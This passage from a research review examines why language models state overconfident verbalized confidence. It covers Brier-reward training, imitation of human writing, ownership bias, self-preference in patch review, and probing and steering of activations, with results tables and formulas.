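Training with the Brier term lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA much more than prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty, which lowered it only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. But on the other datasets its ECE was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

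A 2026 paper argues that this kind of training has a built-in limit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three recent open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. If a model states confidence level i with probability πᵢ, and that level earns an expected reward uᵢ, the training signal for that level is:

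πᵢ × (uᵢ − average expected reward)

If a model states 95% confidence in 99 of every 100 replies, the combined training signal for all confidence levels is at most 0.02 in size. The model may then keep saying 95% even when saying 40% would earn a much higher reward. This bound applies to the plain expected reward, but both teams used a training method that divides rewards by their spread within a group of responses, which can strengthen a weak signal.

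The predicted problem still appeared when Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the Brier reward. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder math test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues did raise AUROC considerably. They started from a base model, whereas Wang, Luo and colleagues started from a finished reasoning model, which may have had a narrower range of confidences to explore.

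Wang, Luo and colleagues try to fix this by first widening that range. They sample 50 responses to each question and train the model to state a confidence halfway between the share that were right and the result for the particular response, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% were right, the target is 70% for a right response and 20% for a wrong one, so the average target across the 50 responses is still 40%. They also balance the training data so that low, middling and high targets appear equally often. They report that this improved both calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, on 16 sets of math and general reasoning questions.

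Code is an obvious place to expect the same problem, because a test suite gives a right-or-wrong reward, but neither team tested this. Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They used a similar squared penalty and found that training on code improved AUROC on math and trivia. This suggests that the missing penalty matters in a similar way in code and outside it.

### Imitation of how people write

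The explanations above all involve something that happens after pretraining, but overconfidence could also come from the pretraining text itself. People who post an answer online usually believe it, and those who add a percentage probably tend to write a high one. A model that predicts such text well would write high percentages too. Xiong and colleagues suggested imitation as a reason for the high, round numbers they saw, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* repeats the idea, but neither paper tests it.

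Some results favor this hypothesis over the others. Damani and colleagues' base model stated about 93% confidence before any reward training. The six base models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* were also poorly calibrated when they had to write a percentage. The researchers asked the models about every answer option in turn, so exactly a quarter of the options were right.

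| Measure (mean of six models) | ECE, base models | ECE, tuned models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Underconfidence could contribute at most 0.25 to these figures, so the base models must have been overconfident about many options. About two thirds of the tuned models' error in stated percentages was already present in the base models. Training with log loss had given the base models good probabilities for answer letters but not good written percentages, as expected if the percentages came partly from imitation.

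The evidence that models imitate human overconfidence is still indirect. A base model may write a common number because it can't use its own uncertainty. The training text of recent base models may also include replies from older chat models, which would carry over the effects of those models' post-training. People also seem less confident when a researcher asks them directly, and participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment often indicated that they were guessing. Models would therefore have to be imitating what people choose to publish rather than how people judge themselves in a test.

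A direct test would train two small models on the same text, with one copy edited so that people express less confidence. If imitation matters, the model trained on the edited copy should state lower confidence on questions that both models answer equally well. A test that requires no new training would take a model whose training text is public and compare the percentages it states with those in the text. Researchers could also ask for confidence on an unfamiliar scale, such as 0 to 37. If the model is copying familiar numbers, its answers should no longer cluster near the top in the same way.

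If models learn overconfidence by imitating people, they should be overconfident about code only to the extent that people write confidently about it. Overconfidence could therefore differ between fields, which the other explanations give less reason to expect. Li and colleagues' results suggest that any such difference between code and math is small.

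## Explanations from how a model judges its own answer

Training may incline a model toward high confidence, but several teams think something also goes wrong when the model is asked to give its confidence as a number. Some of them change what the model sees when it answers, and others examine its internal computation.

### Answers in the model's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as the user's or its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether that label affects the model's confidence in an answer. The researchers showed six open models MMLU questions, pairing each question with each of its four options, one at a time. They presented the option as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and the model then gave its confidence that the answer was correct.

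All six models were more confident on average when the answer was in their own turn. The difference averaged 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages, and 27 for phrases from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

The table shows mean ECE for the six models. The last column is the previous column minus the average improvement the paper reports.

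| Confidence measure | Base models | Tuned models, answer in own turn | Tuned models, answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrases | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 26%" refers to the drop of 0.26 for phrases, which roughly halves the error. On all three measures, moving the answer into the user's message removed at least half of the extra error that came with post-training.

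The models were still overconfident. Only one of the four options is right, so the confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's own turn, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message. The models therefore gave an option from the user 34% to 61% confidence on average, although only 25% of the options were right.

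The better calibration may also owe little to better judgment of individual answers. The Brier score can be written as:

Brier score = (mean confidence − accuracy)² + variance of (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Lowering every confidence by the same amount changes only the first term. For stated percentages, mean confidence fell from about 79% to 61%, which reduces that term by about 0.16, while the Brier score fell by 0.195. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over six different models, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall.

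The effect also appeared on school math, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options, where the average differences were 8 to 20 points. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, they were 8 to 22 points.

The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it seems to have generated. A tendency to agree with the user would have the opposite effect. But on MMLU, the model would not have chosen three of the four answers in its own turn, so that experiment tests the effect of an answer appearing to be the model's own. The prompts also used different wording, "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which could account for part of the difference.

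Wang and Stengel-Eskin, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose a related explanation, that overconfidence comes from suggestibility. A model that is unsure when an actor was born may favor whichever year the prompt mentions. This hypothesis predicts totals well above 100%, but a general habit of giving high numbers would also produce them.

### Do models favor their own patches?

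If models overrate their own work, developers could have a different model review it. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each review patches from both on 25 coding tasks. The success rates below come from the full set of 100 tasks, so the gaps are approximate.

| Reviewer | Author of the patches | Mean estimate | Success rate | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 35% | +39 points | 0.55 |
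| GPT | Gemini | 51% | 22% | +29 points | 0.39 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 22% | +50 points | 0.57 |
| Gemini | GPT | 91% | 35% | +56 points | 0.55 |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues describe as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points, and GPT's patches did work more often. If we treat the average of the two differences, 21 points, as a preference both models share, only 2 points remain for self-preference, far too few to detect with 25 tasks.

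Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain their main finding, since the estimates were too high whoever wrote the patch. This doesn't refute the ownership effect, because the patch was always in the reviewer's prompt rather than in its own turn. The reviewers in the main experiment had roughly the framing that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* recommends, but they were still 34 to 55 points overconfident.

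Whether work appears to be an agent's own could matter more when the agent judges it in the conversation where it did the work, as Barkan and colleagues' agents did. This could be one reason the Claude models in that study grew more confident as they worked.

### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) attribute overconfidence to what they call answer-independence, meaning that a model's stated confidence hardly depends on its answer. They tested Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, MMLU and the logic questions in LogiQA. For each question, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model and, after each answer, recorded the probability it gave to each confidence level, such as each digit from 0 to 9.

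If confidence depends on the answer, these probabilities should change when the answer does. Seo and colleagues compared them for every pair of answers, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log[Q(c) / M(c)]

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and the sums run over the confidence levels c. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Many pairs had values near 0, and Seo and colleagues treat pairs with values up to 0.1 as similar.

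That threshold is more lenient than it looks. Suppose a model gives "9" a 90% probability and "4" a 10% probability after one answer, and 60% and 40% after another. Its average confidence falls noticeably, from 8.5 to 7.0, but the divergence is only 0.09. Some low values are also appropriate, because two sampled answers may both be wrong or may differ only in wording.

Seo and colleagues also measured the model's attention to each part of the text. While stating its confidence, the model gave less weight to the answer than to the question. This supports their account, but attention weights don't show how much a piece of text changes the output.

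Their remedy trains the model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia question, rewarding higher confidence in the right answer than in the wrong one. The table shows results on Gemma for this remedy and for ConfTuner, an existing method that trains stated confidence with a form of the Brier score.

| Questions | No training: ECE | AUROC | ADVICE: ECE | AUROC | ConfTuner: ECE | AUROC |
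|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.53 | 0.062 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 0.210 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.66 | 0.110 | 0.76 |
| LogiQA | 0.391 | 0.51 | 0.119 | 0.58 | 0.184 | 0.71 |

Telling Gemma to consider its answer barely helped, with an ECE of 0.214 on trivia. Training did reduce the overconfidence, but this doesn't establish that answer-independence caused it. The training data show which answers are wrong, and one part of the training objective pulls the average confidence in each pair toward 50%. That would reduce overconfidence even if the model still ignored its answers. ConfTuner also separated right answers from wrong ones better, without a special penalty for answer-independence.

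Answer-independence explains poor discrimination better than it explains high confidence. A model could ignore its answer and still state its usual success rate on similar questions. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia even though it was estimated without an answer. Coding agents' estimates before an attempt can't depend on the answer either, so answer-independence doesn't explain why those estimates are overconfident.

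### Reading confidence from activations

With an open model, researchers can also inspect the intermediate steps of the computation. For each token, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, and updates it in each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from this list:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples. If a probe works on new questions, the activation contains the information, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses it.

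In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe used the activation just before the model began its answer to predict how often it would solve a question in 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when they asked only for that. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the best probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

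The two probes used almost unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between their weights is:

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, an angle of about 88 degrees or more. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result means the two directions are unrelated, not that they conflict. Consistent with this, a confidence probe still explained 96% to 99% as much variance once the ten directions that best predicted accuracy were removed.

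Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to put it into words. Their results suggest why stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. They don't explain why it is too high, since a number unrelated to accuracy could just as well be too low. The accuracy probe may also have learned which questions are hard for any model, and P(IK) has the same problem.

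They also report a "reasoning contamination effect." When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. But this prompt asked for the confidence first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore could not have changed the activations, though the request for a solution may have.

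### Changing the activations

Steering is an intervention. Researchers add a chosen direction v to the activation while the model is running, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has a causal effect on it. To find a direction for confidence, Miao and Ungar asked the model each question with 11 different instructions, which ranged from being extremely cautious to trusting its own reasoning. They then subtracted the average activation when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence.

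On competition math problems, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong negative steering and 99% with strong positive steering. Directions from base models also worked on their post-trained versions, lowering Llama's confidence from 88% to 11%. The direction clearly affects stated confidence, but what it represents is less clear. The instructions differed between the high-confidence and low-confidence examples, so the direction could partly represent having been told to be cautious.

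The figures without steering also vary between experiments. Llama's mean confidence on MMLU is 48.5% in one table and 18.7% in another.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the model toward it. ECE on the math problems fell from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11. But steering only made the model state the probe's estimate, which a program could have reported directly. The improvement confirms that the estimate is useful, but not that the model was originally overconfident because it failed to use it.

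### Components that raise confidence

Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise stated confidence in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

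When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers replaced it with the right one and ran the confidence step again. They selected cases where this sharply lowered confidence, so that the model had been more confident in its own error than in the truth. They measured its leaning toward high confidence from the raw scores it gave to possible replies:

leaning = mean score of high numbers (70 to 99) − mean score of low numbers (0 to 30)

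They first estimated how much each connection between components contributed to this leaning, then removed connections to test the estimates. Removing the top 3,000, less than 0.6% of them all, eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning on two question sets. The effective components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and many were the same across question sets.

The removal tests were necessary because several early components in Llama ranked highly in the estimates, but disabling them one at a time had no effect.

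Steering the ten highest-ranked components lowered ECE on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Slightly weaker steering of Llama gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The stronger steering therefore improved calibration but made confidence less informative about individual answers. Platt scaling, which changes only the stated numbers, had a lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that steering beats such corrections, since their aim was to find the mechanism.

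A further test complicates the idea of answer-independence. In one example, Qwen said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. The researchers replaced such errors with the right answer, a plausible wrong one such as "priest", or something unrelated such as "board game". On average, the leaning fell by 8.5 with the right answer, 7.7 with the plausible wrong one and 8.7 with the unrelated one.

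Zhao and colleagues consider this consistent with the findings of Seo and colleagues. But Qwen's confidence did depend on the answer. It was highest for the answer Qwen had given, though it depended little on whether a replacement was right. All the replacements appeared in Qwen's own turn, so presenting an answer as Qwen's own was not enough to keep confidence high. The researchers selected these cases because the right answer lowered Qwen's confidence, so the test can't show how common the pattern is.

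### When the model computes its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when someone asks, or it might evaluate each answer while writing it and store the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B answering trivia. They focused on the model's activation at the line break right after the answer. A model processes text in order, so this activation can't reflect a later request for confidence.

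Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the next token had no effect. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. The researchers also copied the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions did not produce this drop.

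Another intervention blocked the last token's access to parts of the text. Blocking direct access to the question or answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than in a control test. Blocking access to the line break changed it up to 21% of the time. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. The effects were only partial, and Kumaran and colleagues accept that other routes may contribute.

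They also found that the stored evaluation is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the line-break activation explained 38%. This comparison is correlational, unlike the steering and copying experiments.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of answer-independence. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's activations with averages, high confidence dropped to the lowest level. A weaker version could still be true, because a model might detect that an answer is missing without being able to distinguish between two plausible ones. The models also differed, with Gemma 3 27B having an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, compared with 0.53 for the smaller Gemma 2 model that Seo and colleagues tested.

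The main patterns also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But in Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, probably because the reasoning text carried the same information. These findings don't explain overconfidence by themselves, since a stored evaluation can be too high, too low or accurate.

### Code and frontier models

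Of these experiments, only the self-preference test uses code. The activation studies cover trivia, exam questions and math, on open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat these studies on closed commercial models without access to the activations. GPT-5.2 and the two patch reviewers were much closer to the frontier, but their developers have since released newer models.

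Researchers could test the ownership effect on code by showing a model the same patch once in its own turn and once in the user's message, keeping all other wording the same. With an open coding model, they could also train a probe on the activation just after a patch and see whether the probe predicts the test results better than the model's stated confidence does. To find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects, they would then have to change the activation and measure how the model's stated confidence changes.
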